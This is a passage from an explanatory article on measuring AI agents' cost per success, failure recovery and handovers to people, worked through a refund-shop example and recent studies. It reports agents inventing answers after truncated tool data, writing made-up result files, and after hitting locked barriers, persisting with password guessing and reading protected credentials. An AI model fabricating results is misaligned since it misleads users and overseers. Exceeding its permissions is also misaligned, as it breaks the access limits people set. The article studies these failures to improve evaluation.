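| What the total includes | Total | Correct outcomes | Cost per correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
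| The agent's runs | $500 | 700 | $0.71 |
| Runs, checks and staff time | $1,350 | 865 | $1.56 |
| Runs, checks, staff time and false passes | $4,050 | 865 | $4.68 |
| Staff handle every request, without the agent | $4,000 | 1,000 | $4.00 |

With all costs included, the agent is more expensive than having people do all the work. It would break even if each false pass cost about $15.60, the value of L that solves (1,350 + 135L)/865 = 4.

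The calculation above assumes that the customer never gets a correct refund. If the $20 includes correcting the mistake, all 1,000 requests end correctly at a cost of $4.05 each, and the break-even loss rises to about $19.60. At Erol and colleagues' staff cost of $2.06 per task, the original break-even loss falls to about $6, because the agent saves less when staff are cheaper.

The general formula uses c for the cost of a run, k for a check, h for a person's time on one request and a for the pass rate. As before, β is the checker's false-pass rate:

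cost per correct outcome = [c + k + (1 − a)h + (1 − p)βL] / [1 − (1 − p)β]

It shows where the shop should spend its effort. Even if the agent's runs were free, a correct outcome would cost $4.10, still more than a person. Adding the 30-day rule to the checker would help much more. False passes would fall from 135 to 85, staff would finish 215 requests instead of 200, and the cost would drop to $3.40. (Changing which requests go to staff could lower it further.)

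The audit also costs money. If judging one refund takes as much staff time as handling one, 200 labels cost $800, more than all the agent's runs combined. For a shop with 1,000 requests a month, a monthly audit adds $0.80 to the cost of each request, and a yearly audit adds about $0.07.

### Whether completed tasks are getting cheaper

Prices per token have fallen for years, but a completed task gets cheaper only if agents don't use enough extra tokens to offset the drop. Erol and colleagues tracked the cheapest way to solve each problem as new models appeared between May 2024 and February 2025. The cost halved about every 2.6 months for MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, and about every 7.1 months for the AIME problems.

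This measure can never rise, because each new model adds an option and the old ones stay on the list. The halving times come from a fitted curve with a floor, so they apply only to the part of the cost above that floor. A buyer who uses one model for everything won't see the full saving.

Thinkingbox shows a less consistent trend for newer models. By the calculation used in the table above, Claude Opus 4.6 used about 502,000 tokens per success and Opus 5 about 592,000, although Opus 5 succeeded twice as often. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 the figure fell from about 473,000 to 224,000, then rose to 360,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 385,000 for Astra. If the price per token stayed the same, the cost per success fell only between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 and rose in the other steps.

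Part of the increase may improve reliability. Opus 5 used 828,000 tokens for each task that it always solved, compared with about 1.17 million for Opus 4.6. Which model uses tokens more efficiently therefore depends on whether the buyer needs occasional or dependable success.

### What a cost figure must state

Many of these comparisons are impossible because papers don't report costs. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) examined the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older question-and-answer or coding benchmarks. None of the eight agent papers disclosed the cost of running the models. One gave the number of model calls, but the audit's scoring rules required token counts or dollar amounts.

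The audit was a pilot with a single auditor, who scored two of the eight papers from their abstracts and code repositories. It covered the benchmarks' original papers, not later studies that use them, so it doesn't show that agent research in general leaves costs out. Kapoor and colleagues, for example, published costs with their leaderboard. Their 21,730 runs cost $40,000, or about $1.84 each.

A dollar figure alone may not be enough. *Efficient Agents* lists what appears to be the same GPT-4.1 agent, with the same accuracy and the same 243,000 tokens per question, at $0.521 in one table and $0.705 in others. The gap could come from different treatment of discounted input or from a mistake. With separate input and output token counts and a price list, a reader could work out which figure to use.

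Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for input and output tokens, tool calls, elapsed time, and the dollar cost with the source of the prices. For a cost *per success* to be comparable, it also has to come with the following:

- the definition of success, and whether the count is of accepted runs or of true successes, with a margin of error if it comes from an audit;
- the versions of the model, harness and checker, and the date of the runs, because providers can change the model behind a name;
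- any charges besides the agent's own tokens, such as paid tools, judge models, staff time and losses from wrong results;
- the treatment of retries, crashes and runs that hit a limit, and what the limits were;
- the number of tasks and of runs per task, how many tasks the agent never solved, and whether the figure divides total cost by total successes or averages the cost of each task.

Publishing the cost and verdict of every run is simplest. Readers can then calculate whichever figure they need and look for errors such as the double-counted model calls on Kapoor and colleagues' leaderboard.

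## Recovery after a failure

Cost per success combines smooth runs with runs in which something went wrong. During a refund, the payment service may time out, the database may return only part of an order, or the agent may open the wrong customer's file. The customer may still get the right refund, depending on what happens next. Researchers summarise this as a recovery rate, but use the term for at least four different quantities.

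### Four rates with one name

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 refund runs meet an error, and 140 of those 400 end in true success.

| Rate | Refund example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected, out of all errors | 600 of 1,000 errors | 60% |
| Runs that still succeed, out of all runs that met an error | 140 of 400 runs | 35% |
| Runs repaired, out of those with a detected error | 120 of 240 runs | 50% |
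| Success rate with an error, divided by success rate without one | 35% / 93% | 0.38 |

The agent corrected a high share of errors, but many runs still failed because one uncorrected error can make a run fail even if the agent corrected four others. The 50% covers only the 240 runs in which a tool returned an error message. In the other 160, the tool returned wrong or incomplete data that looked normal, and only 20 of those runs succeeded. The last rate compares all 400 runs that had errors with the 600 that had none, of which 560 succeeded.

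It is best to reserve the unqualified term *recovery rate* for the 35%, because this figure counts the customers who got the right refund. The shop's dashboard shows the share of runs that the checker accepts. If the checker's sensitivity s and false-pass rate β are the same after an error as elsewhere, it accepts 0.95 × 140 + 0.45 × 260 = 250 of the 400 runs, an apparent recovery rate of 62.5%.

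Of the shop's 135 false passes, 117 are in these 400 runs. Nearly half of the accepted runs that met an error are therefore false passes, compared with 3% of those that met none. β may differ after an error, but the audit limits the difference. If s stays at 0.95 and false passes still total 135, the checker accepts between 57% and 67% of the 400 runs. To measure the true recovery rate, reviewers have to label a random sample of the runs that met an error. A hundred labels would give the rate to within about 9 percentage points.

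### Breaking a tool on purpose

An evaluator who waits for errors to happen may see few of them, and they tend to occur on difficult tasks. The evaluator can instead cause errors deliberately, which is called *fault injection*. Software between the agent and its tools intercepts a call and returns an error, alters the data or drops the reply.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) had agents work with real files, databases and a local web server on 30 tasks with known answers. Each task had a second route to the answer. They introduced each fault at the first call that used a chosen tool on a chosen target, such as a file. Some of the nine types of fault, including timeouts and locked databases, were temporary, and each retry had a 50% chance of working. Others, including denied permissions and truncated results, persisted through every retry.

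Rabanser and colleagues instead injected faults at random, with a probability of 0.2. Random injection needs less preparation, but it can expose some agents to more faults than others. If every call has a 20% chance of failing, an agent that makes three calls has a 49% chance of encountering at least one fault, while an agent that makes ten calls has an 89% chance.

A planned fault may also have no effect. In 118 of Kaynar and colleagues' 2,100 runs with a planned fault, the agent never made the call that would have triggered it. In another 84, the fault occurred but changed nothing, for instance because the result to be truncated had only one row. The agents answered correctly in 45.6% of all 2,100 runs. Excluding the 202 runs where the fault had no effect would give a recovery rate of about 40% to 50%, depending on how many of those runs ended correctly.

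### Failures that raise no alarm

Kaynar and colleagues sorted the final answers into three groups. Two of these were invented answers, which state a wrong or unsupported result as fact, and honest failures, which report that the data were unavailable or give no result.

| Agent's model | Correct | Honest failure | Invented answer | Invented answers as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 26.9% | 5.5% | 17% |
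| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 18.1% | 19.0% | 51% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 48.4% | 18.7% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 55.2% | 25.9% | 32% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had similar recovery rates, but about half of Haiku's failures were invented answers, compared with about a sixth of DeepSeek's. Unlike a reported failure, an invented answer gives the user no reason to look for the data elsewhere.

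The type of fault mattered even more than the model. After a denied permission, agents were correct in only 6.6% of runs but honestly reported failure in 78.1%. After a truncated result, they were correct in 39.5% and invented an answer in 38.3%. In one case, an agent added up the half of the rows it had received and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. The denied permission looks like the worse fault if recovery rate is the only measure, but truncated data led to far more false answers.

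Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the content a tool returns affects how often agents invent answers, keeping the point of failure fixed and varying only that content. Agents invented answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data and in 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial. They call the mechanism *silent ingestion*: the agent accepts the damaged data when it first receives them and bases its answer on them. When a fault returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs. A refund agent that receives only half of an order's payment history could similarly miss an earlier refund and pay again.

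Safeguards triggered by error messages miss faults that don't produce one. Kaynar and colleagues added a second, stronger model that monitored the agent and advised it after an error appeared, and code that compared the final answer with the tools' outputs. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and invented ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. With truncated data, invented answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because the monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 runs. A recovery rate calculated only from runs in which the monitor acted would leave out more than two-thirds of the runs with truncated data.

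An instruction never to invent data reduced invented answers overall to 13.7%, but it didn't reduce them when data was truncated, since the agent didn't detect that anything was missing. Reasoning before each action seems to help more. Without that step, the share of correct answers stayed the same, but invented answers rose to 25.6%.

### The same task with and without the fault

An agent that fails after a fault might have failed anyway. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, therefore ran every workflow in pairs, once normally and once with a fault, from the same random seed. Let Cᵢ be 1 if the normal run of pair i succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let Fᵢ be the same for the run with the fault. Over N pairs:

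unconditional recovery = ΣFᵢ / N

conditional recovery = ΣCᵢFᵢ / ΣCᵢ

Conditional recovery counts only the pairs in which the agent succeeded without a fault. Suppose the refund shop reruns its 400 troubled requests on a test copy of its systems, without the errors, and the agent gets 320 right. If the agent had also succeeded on 130 of those 320 with the errors, conditional recovery is 130/320, or 41%, compared with an unconditional 35%. The ratio of the success rate with errors to the rate without them was 0.38 when the error-free requests were 600 other, probably easier ones. On the same 400 requests, it is 140/320, or 0.44.

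In their main experiment, Sah and colleagues gave two small Llama models 12 business workflows, such as renewing a subscription or sending a wire transfer. The fault was a *lost acknowledgment*, in which the server makes the change but its confirmation never arrives. The agent sees only a failed call and can't tell whether the change went through.

Across 2,880 pairs of runs, 83.5% of the normal runs and 39.0% of the runs with the fault succeeded. Conditional recovery was 46.7%. All 1,124 successes with the fault came from pairs whose normal run had also succeeded, so conditional recovery here equals the ratio of the two success rates.

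Many of the failures were duplicates, which an ordinary check of the final answer could miss. With the simplest recovery method, in which software repeats a failed call up to three times, the same change took effect more than once in 53.3% of pairs. A second method attached a label called an *idempotency key* to each request so that the server could recognise and ignore repeats. Conditional recovery rose from 42.8% to 53.5%, but with only 12 workflows, the 95% interval for this gain ran from zero to 24 points. The keys worked only in the three workflows where the server supported them, and recovery in those workflows was 100%.

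With simple retries, the newer models Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 had conditional recovery rates of 21% and 22%, about half those of the Llama models. Sah and colleagues don't explain the difference. Gemini caused duplicates in 66% of pairs, more than the Llama models, but GLM caused them in 51%, about the same as the Llama models, so duplicates alone can't account for it.

The surrounding software does the retrying, so these figures depend on the retry rule as much as on the model. Changing the servers made a much larger difference than changing the model. When Sah and colleagues made the servers in all 12 workflows recognise idempotency keys, conditional recovery for the two newer models rose from 33% to 97%.

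The timing of the fault mattered just as much. The table gives conditional recovery for the newer models on the four workflows where the researchers could place a fault at all three moments. They later added the second method, which, before retrying, checks whether the change has already happened.

| When the fault strikes | Retry at once | Check first, then retry |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 77% | 77% |
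| Partway through | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43% | 75% |

An agent that fails before changing anything can safely retry. If it fails after making the change, it needs to know whether the first attempt worked, which a refund agent could find out from the ledger. A half-finished change is harder to recover from, because knowing about it doesn't repair it. Checking before retrying rescued only one of the four workflows, a cloud deployment. In one of the other three, the interrupted operation had left a lock file that blocked every later attempt.

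Results vary from run to run, so some pairs would end differently even if the fault were harmless. The 77% therefore doesn't mean that an early fault ruined 23% of otherwise good runs. Running every workflow twice without a fault would show how much of the loss is due to chance. UndoBench also uses imitation services and allows only one fault per run.

### Princeton's reliability measures

Rabanser and colleagues, at Princeton University, reached a much more favourable result with a similar ratio:

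fault robustness = min(accuracy with faults / accuracy without faults, 1)

One study tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on GAIA's research questions and on 26 τ-bench airline tasks with verified grading. Most models scored near the top of the scale. The faults in these tests included timeouts and error responses, which an agent can see. UndoBench's main experiment placed its fault where repeating the call does harm. The two results are compatible if current agents deal well with visible, harmless faults and badly with ambiguous ones.

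The ratio also doesn't show how good the agent is. An agent whose accuracy falls from 20% to 19% scores 0.95, while one that falls from 90% to 72% scores 0.80, although the second completes nearly four times as many tasks when faults occur. Capping the score at 1 removes chance gains but not chance losses, so even a harmless fault would on average produce a score slightly below 1.

Fault robustness is one of twelve measures that Rabanser and colleagues group into four dimensions:

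| Dimension | What they measure | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether five runs of a task have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Outcomes varied in all models |
| Robustness | Accuracy with faults, altered data formats or reworded instructions, relative to normal accuracy | Most models coped with faults and altered formats, but many were sensitive to rewording |
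| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its results | Confidence became more realistic, but on GAIA it did not get better at separating successes from failures |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the harm is | Newer models broke fewer rules; the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund |

The consistency score for outcomes is the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A refund request that the agent gets right in three of five runs scores 0.04. A request scores 1 if the agent always gets it right or always gets it wrong, so the consistency score is useful only alongside a success rate.

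Rabanser and colleagues calculate an overall reliability score by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave out safety because an average could hide rare but severe harm. The score improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, and it improved more on τ-bench than on GAIA. The researchers used one scaffold (the control software around the model) per benchmark, so results might differ with other scaffolds.

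### How the error reaches the model

An agent may respond differently to the same error depending on where it appears in the conversation. Woo, Conde and Reviriego tested this in *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), using open models and three kinds of error. The agent should repeat the call after a temporary error, correct a value after a fixable one, and stop and tell the user after a permanent one.

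When the error message was left in the tool's reply, as usual, five of the first six models repeated the call after at most 37% of temporary errors. The same five models responded correctly to almost all temporary and fixable errors once the failed call was removed and the error was restated in a note attached to the user's request.

However, Llama-3.1-8B no longer stopped after permanent errors. Even when told not to call any tool again, it stopped in 0 of 60 cases. When the note came in a new user message after the failed call, it stopped in 59 of 60. The larger Llama-3.3-70B stopped in 95% of cases with the usual format, 2% with the failed call removed and 100% with the note after the call.

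Woo and colleagues built the last format into the software that runs the model, along with a sentence of advice for each kind of error. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with injected tool faults, the pass rate on visible errors rose by 14.2 points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. Part of this gain comes from agents that stopped without finishing the task, which ToolMaze counts as a pass after a permanent fault. There was no measurable gain on a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet, which compares the final state after several turns.

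The new format also reduced invented results in a small test with a coding agent. In 12 runs, a data service refused access. With the notes, the agent reported the problem every time. Without them, it reported the problem in 7 runs and wrote a file of made-up results in 5.

Anyone comparing how well two models recover therefore has to give both the errors in the same form, and even then the form may suit one model better. The advice can also be dangerous, because for temporary errors it includes the statement that a retry should succeed. If a payment went through and only the acknowledgment was lost, a retry could make the payment again. Woo and colleagues recommend limiting the advice to tools that only read data or are known to be safe to repeat.

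### Agreeing on the best way to recover

After a failure, the refund shop could have the agent retry, have it check the current state first, or switch to another agent. Some evaluators save the failed state, try each action several times from that state, and record which does best. If the same action does best in a second round of trials, the result seems stable.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, prove that such agreement can't show whether any of the actions works. Suppose verifying succeeds 90% of the time and retrying 80%. In a harder case, the rates are 20% and 10%. With one try of each:

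| Result | Success rates 0.9 and 0.8 | Success rates 0.2 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Only verifying succeeds | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| Only retrying succeeds | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| Tie | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The distribution of winners is the same whether the two actions have success rates of 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. In most ties, both actions succeed in the easier case and both fail in the harder one. The distributions also match for any number of tries, because swapping successes with failures, and the two actions with each other, leaves the difference between their scores unchanged. This swap turns the rates (0.9, 0.8) into (1 − 0.8, 1 − 0.9), which is (0.2, 0.1).

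Xu and colleagues took 12 failed command-line tasks from RecoveryBench, a benchmark of saved states, and let three versions of GPT-5.6 retry, verify or replace the agent. For Luna, one of the versions, with one try per action, the same set of actions came out best in two separate rounds 85.4% of the time. But the selected actions succeeded in only 1.4% of further tries. Whenever the two rounds matched, all three actions had tied by failing in both.

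Poor recovery doesn't explain all of this, since only 364 of the 864 attempts reached the benchmark's own check and 487 failed because the model didn't follow the required protocol. But agreement also didn't track success on planning tasks where recovery usually worked. For one model, agreement fell from 40% to 8% as the number of tries per action rose from one to four, only because ties became rarer, while success stayed at about 76%.

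Xu and colleagues recommend publishing the agreement along with the share of comparisons in which every action failed, the selected action's success rate in fresh tries, and the average success rate of all actions. Evaluators already have the data for these numbers. On the 12 failed tasks, choosing actions by average outcome led to success in 6.5% of further tries, compared with 1.3% when choosing by agreement.

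### Errors that nobody injected

Agents also make mistakes when every tool works. Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, marked 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs. In one, the agent typed an airport code into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. The agents corrected 54.8% of the errors on OSWorld's desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, without outside help. Most corrections were quick, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on the web, but the slowest took 78 and 48 steps. (Two language models proposed the labels, and three researchers who could see those proposals checked them.)

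An agent can correct its errors and still fail the task. Agents completed the task in 60.0% of runs in which they corrected every marked error. When they corrected only some, they completed it in 18.0% of runs, no better than the 20.6% when they corrected none. The success of a fifth of the uncorrected runs suggests that some of the errors were harmless.

How well an agent recovers from injected faults doesn't necessarily predict how it will handle other errors. An agent may retry after every timeout and still not notice that it has opened the wrong customer's file. Even for tool faults, the overall recovery rate depends on how common each type is. Kaynar and colleagues' agents recovered from 60% of timeouts and 6.6% of denied permissions. At those rates, an agent would recover from 55% of faults in a shop with nine timeouts for every denied permission, but only 12% if the proportions were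 reversed. Real faults also come in clusters, as when an outage blocks both the payment tool and the ledger that the agent would use to check it.

The shop can make its tests more realistic by counting the faults in its own logs and injecting them in the same proportions. It can then compare the result with a labelled sample of real incidents. The logs will undercount silent faults, so the shop also needs to search ordinary-looking runs for missing or altered data. Some benchmarks use live services instead of injecting faults. Woo and colleagues mention MCP-Atlas, whose services return real rate limits and mismatched data formats.

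Another drawback of natural errors is that their number depends on the agent. Duan and colleagues count an error that returns after a correction as a new error, so an agent that makes and fixes the same typing slip five times adds five corrections to its record. After correcting one error, agents corrected 76.0% of later errors of the same type, but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked before. Another possible reason is that the errors agents repeat and correct are the easy ones.

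An agent can also raise its recovery rate by making more errors that are easy to fix. Suppose a new version of the refund agent mistypes the order number in 300 of the 600 runs that used to be error-free, and corrects it immediately. Of those 300 runs, 280 still end in a correct refund. Now 700 runs meet an error and 420 of them succeed, so the recovery rate rises from 35% to 60%, but the total number of correct refunds stays the same.

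The share of runs that meet an error, e, explains the difference:

success rate = (1 − e) × success rate without an error + e × recovery rate

The overall success rate is 0.6 × 0.933 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.70 for the old version and 0.3 × 0.933 + 0.7 × 0.60 = 0.70 for the new one. If the developers then fix the typing slips, the recovery rate falls back to 35%, and a manager who watches only that number will think the fix made the agent worse.

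## Whether handing a task to a person was useful

An agent that can't recover from an error can still hand the task to a person, which researchers call *escalation*. The agent may hand over the whole task or ask a single question, and sometimes the software around the agent hands the task over without waiting for the agent to ask. The refund shop already hands 200 of its 1,000 requests to staff, who finish every one that the checker rejects. Staff time costs the same whether or not the agent needed help, so the shop has to compare that cost with the losses that handovers prevent.

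### Precision, recall and value

A request needs help if it would otherwise end in failure. *Precision* is the share of escalated requests that needed help, and *recall* is the share of requests needing help that the shop escalated. Of the 200 rejected refunds, 165 were wrong, so precision is 165/200, or 82.5%. The agent got 300 refunds wrong, so recall is 165/300, or 55%. Staff never see the other 45% of failures because the checker accepts them, and this share is the checker's false-pass rate, β.

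The shop can catch more of those failures by looking for errors during the run. The checker accepts about 250 of the runs that hit an error, and 117 of these are wrong. If the shop sends all 250 to staff as well, precision falls to 63% (282/450) and recall rises to 94% (282/300).

Neither number shows whether the change is worth making. For that, the shop needs the value of the handovers in money:

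value = loss without the handover − loss with it − cost of the person's time

The table assumes that a wrong refund costs the shop $20, that a handover takes $4 of staff time and that staff make no mistakes.

| Requests sent to staff | Failures among them | Precision | Recall | Loss avoided | Staff time | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 chosen at random | 60 | 30% | 20% | $1,200 | $800 | $400 |
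| The 200 rejected runs | 165 | 82.5% | 55% | $3,300 | $800 | $2,500 |
| Those 200 and the 250 accepted runs that met an error | 282 | 63% | 94% | $5,640 | $1,800 | $3,840 |
| All 1,000 | 300 | 30% | 100% | $6,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |

The extra 250 handovers save the shop $1,340, despite their lower precision. Only 18 wrong refunds remain, and the total cost, including the agent's runs and the checks, falls from $4,050 to $2,710. The cost per correct outcome falls from $4.68 to $2.76, compared with $4.00 if staff handled everything without the agent.

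Even random handovers are worth $400, because staff are more reliable than the agent. Better results after handovers therefore don't, alone, show that the right requests went to staff.

The value also depends on what the shop would have done instead. The table assumes it would have kept the agent's results. Suppose the agent could retry the 200 rejected requests for $0.55 each, and this would correct 40 of the 165 failures without making any correct refunds wrong. Sending the 200 to staff instead would prevent 125 more failures and cost $690 more, so the handovers would be worth $1,810 rather than $2,500.

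### When a handover pays

Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives a rule for single cases. Let p be the chance that the agent's result is right, q the chance that the helper's is, h the cost of a handover and L the loss from a failure. Keeping the agent's result costs (1 − p)L on average, and handing over costs h + (1 − q)L. Handing over is therefore cheaper when:

p < q − h/L

If a shop's staff are always right, the threshold is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8, so a handover is worthwhile when the agent's chance of failure exceeds 20%. If staff are right only 90% of the time, that chance has to exceed 30%.

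The shop should apply the rule to each group of requests, not to the average of everything it escalates. The failure rate is 82.5% among rejected runs, 47% among accepted runs that met an error and 3% among the other 550 accepted runs. The first two groups are above the threshold. Sending the third to staff would cost $2,200 and prevent $360 of losses. A manager who insisted on a precision of at least 80% would escalate only the first group and lose the $1,340 gain from escalating the second.

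Shaikh's rule also covers decisions made partway through a run, when a handover saves the rest of the agent's costs. Before a refund run starts, that saving is $0.50, which raises the threshold on p from 0.8 to 0.825. The agent succeeds only 70% of the time, so if the shop had to decide then and couldn't tell the requests apart, it should send them all to staff, at $4 a request instead of $6.50 for the agent's run and its expected mistakes. Running the agent first is worthwhile because the checker's verdict and the error log then separate the safe results from the risky ones.

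Shaikh calls this the option value of continuing and treats the choice as an optimal-stopping problem. Each further step costs something but may show whether a handover is necessary. Waiting is riskier when the agent can do lasting harm, because a late handover avoids the $20 loss only if staff can get the money back.

The rule works well only if the estimate of p is accurate. If the agent reports 90% confidence on requests that it gets right 60% of the time, the shop lets the agent handle them and loses $8 on each on average, when a handover would have cost $4. Shaikh proves a limit on the extra cost that depends on how far the estimates are from the truth, and concludes that improving the estimates matters more than refining the decision rule.

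The theory assumes the helper is equally reliable on every case, but requests the agent fails on may also be harder for staff. Shaikh's helper is a stronger model, not a person, and his tests used simulations and one pair of small coding models.

### Asking for missing information

Sometimes an agent needs only one fact from a person. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues at Scale AI (2026) tested whether agents notice when a fact is missing. They took 150 software tasks and 150 database questions from existing benchmarks, and annotators planted three to five *blockers* (missing, ambiguous or contradictory information) in each. One database question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining "quick". Another asks about schools in northern California but names southern ones.

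The agent can ask a simulated person questions. A language model compares each question with the list of blockers. If the question targets a blocker, the agent receives the missing detail. Otherwise, it is told "irrelevant question". Most blockers become visible only after the agent starts work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database questions but not explore the databases, the share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

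The benchmark's score, Ask-F1, combines precision P, here the share of questions that target a blocker, with recall R, the share of blockers that the agent's questions resolve:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays low if either is low. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five blockers has 80% recall but only 8% precision, which gives an Ask-F1 of 14.5%.

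The table shows how many tasks each model solved in at least one of three attempts, first with all the information supplied and then when it had to ask.

| Task and model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
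| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

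(The paper's text gives 38% and 12% as the best results when models had to ask, where its table has 39.3% and 9.4%.)

The benchmark's design makes these drops larger than they would be in ordinary work. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, and a single unresolved blocker is enough to fail a task. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each of four blockers resolves all four only 14% of the time. The results still show that the models often failed to ask when they needed to.

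The GPT models seldom detected that anything was missing. Opus 4.6 did so more often but didn't always act on it. In 45% of its failures that a model judge classed as task-alignment problems, Opus wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

Training can improve how usefully a model asks for help. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a reward of 0.3 for each question that identified a blocker, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward based on the share of blockers found. The model's Ask-F1 and success rate both rose on new tasks. Training on database tasks also helped on software tasks, and vice versa, though the tests covered only 30 tasks of each kind.

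### What F1 leaves out

A higher Ask-F1 doesn't always mean more solved tasks. On the software tasks, Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 of the four models and solved the most. F1 gives partial credit for resolving three blockers out of four, even if the fourth makes the task fail. It also penalizes extra questions, even if they did no harm beyond taking up someone's time.

F1 ignores costs as well. For the refund shop, it can be written as:

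F1 = 2 × failures escalated / (requests escalated + all failures)

In this form, one needless handover lowers the score as much as one failure that needed help and didn't get it. But a needless handover costs the shop $4, while a missed failure costs it $16 more than a handover would have.

Sending 450 requests to staff gives an F1 of 0.75 and a value of $3,840. A more selective rule that sends only 220, of which 210 are failures, would have a higher F1, 0.81, but a lower value, $3,320. If staff time cost $15 a case, the selective rule would be worth $900 and the broader one would lose $1,110. The shop can't use F1 to choose between them because F1 doesn't change with the cost of staff time.

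F1 also doesn't measure the quality of the help. Trinh and colleagues' simulated person answers immediately and is always right, and a question can count as relevant even if it combines two blockers or is asked too late to be useful.

### Carrying on after the evidence is in

An agent may also meet a barrier that it has no authority to remove. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents recognise such barriers. They took 102 solvable repair tasks from Python projects and introduced one of twelve faults into each run. Six were lasting barriers, such as a source folder that only an administrator can change. The other six prevented testing but not editing, went away after a retry, or were reports of a bug that no longer existed.

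For each lasting barrier, the researchers listed the observations that together establish it. For a locked folder, the list is a refused edit plus either proof that another user owns the files or a refused attempt to change their permissions. The agent has sufficient evidence once it has seen everything on the list, and anything it does after that counts as persistence.

Eight models ran with and without a tool for handing a task to a person. The comparison covers 4,271 pairs of runs where the agent faced a lasting barrier and collected enough evidence in both runs.

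| After sufficient evidence | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Further tool calls, on average | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs that ended within ten steps | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs that continued to a limit, usually 80 steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Agents collected enough evidence to recognize the barrier in 98.6% of all baseline runs with a lasting barrier, after 7.5 steps on average, so failing to notice it wasn't the problem. They could also stop honestly, because the form for finishing a task let them mark the result as unverified.

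The unsafe requests included guessing passwords and reading protected credentials. All the unsafe requests detected in these baseline runs came after the evidence was sufficient. The decline may partly reflect shorter runs, which leave fewer chances to try something unsafe. The tool also came with instructions on when to use it, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the tool and the instructions.

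Agents with the tool handed over 3,150 of the 4,344 runs that had lasting barriers, a recall of 73%. Recall ranged from 94% for GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro to 20% for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which usually submitted unverified work instead.

Giving agents a tool for handing a task to a person also makes it easier for them to stop when a retry would have worked. In one condition, the agent's working environment rejected two calls and then recovered. Agents handed over 10 of the 816 runs in this condition, and all ten ended without a usable fix. GPT-5.6 Terra handed over nine of them, and one other model handed over the tenth. In 14 other runs by these two models, the fault also first appeared while the agent was editing a file, but the agent carried on. All 14 produced a fix, and eight of the fixes passed the tests.

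Ten in 816 is only 1.2%, but temporary faults may be far more common than lasting ones in practice. At these rates, if this kind of outage happened 60 times as often as a lasting barrier, about half the agents' handovers would be premature.

GPT-5.6 Terra, acting as judge, rated 74% of the handover tickets as containing enough information for a person to act on. Nearly all the tickets named the barrier and the help required, but 36% didn't fully describe what the agent had already done and checked. Only 54% of runs with a lasting barrier, including those with no ticket, ended in a ticket it rated sufficient. The judge gave its own tickets the highest ratings, although it couldn't see which model had written them. Nobody has compared its ratings with human ratings.

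### A stricter measure of a useful handover

Chen, Zhao and colleagues also tested a monitor for models that seldom use the tool. When the agent's observations matched the pattern of a lasting barrier, the monitor reminded the agent to review what it could still do and offered a ticket already filled in with the errors and attempted commands. They tested it with Qwen3-Coder-30B on 102 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each with five lasting barriers. If the agent handed over the task, a script removed the barrier and the agent continued.

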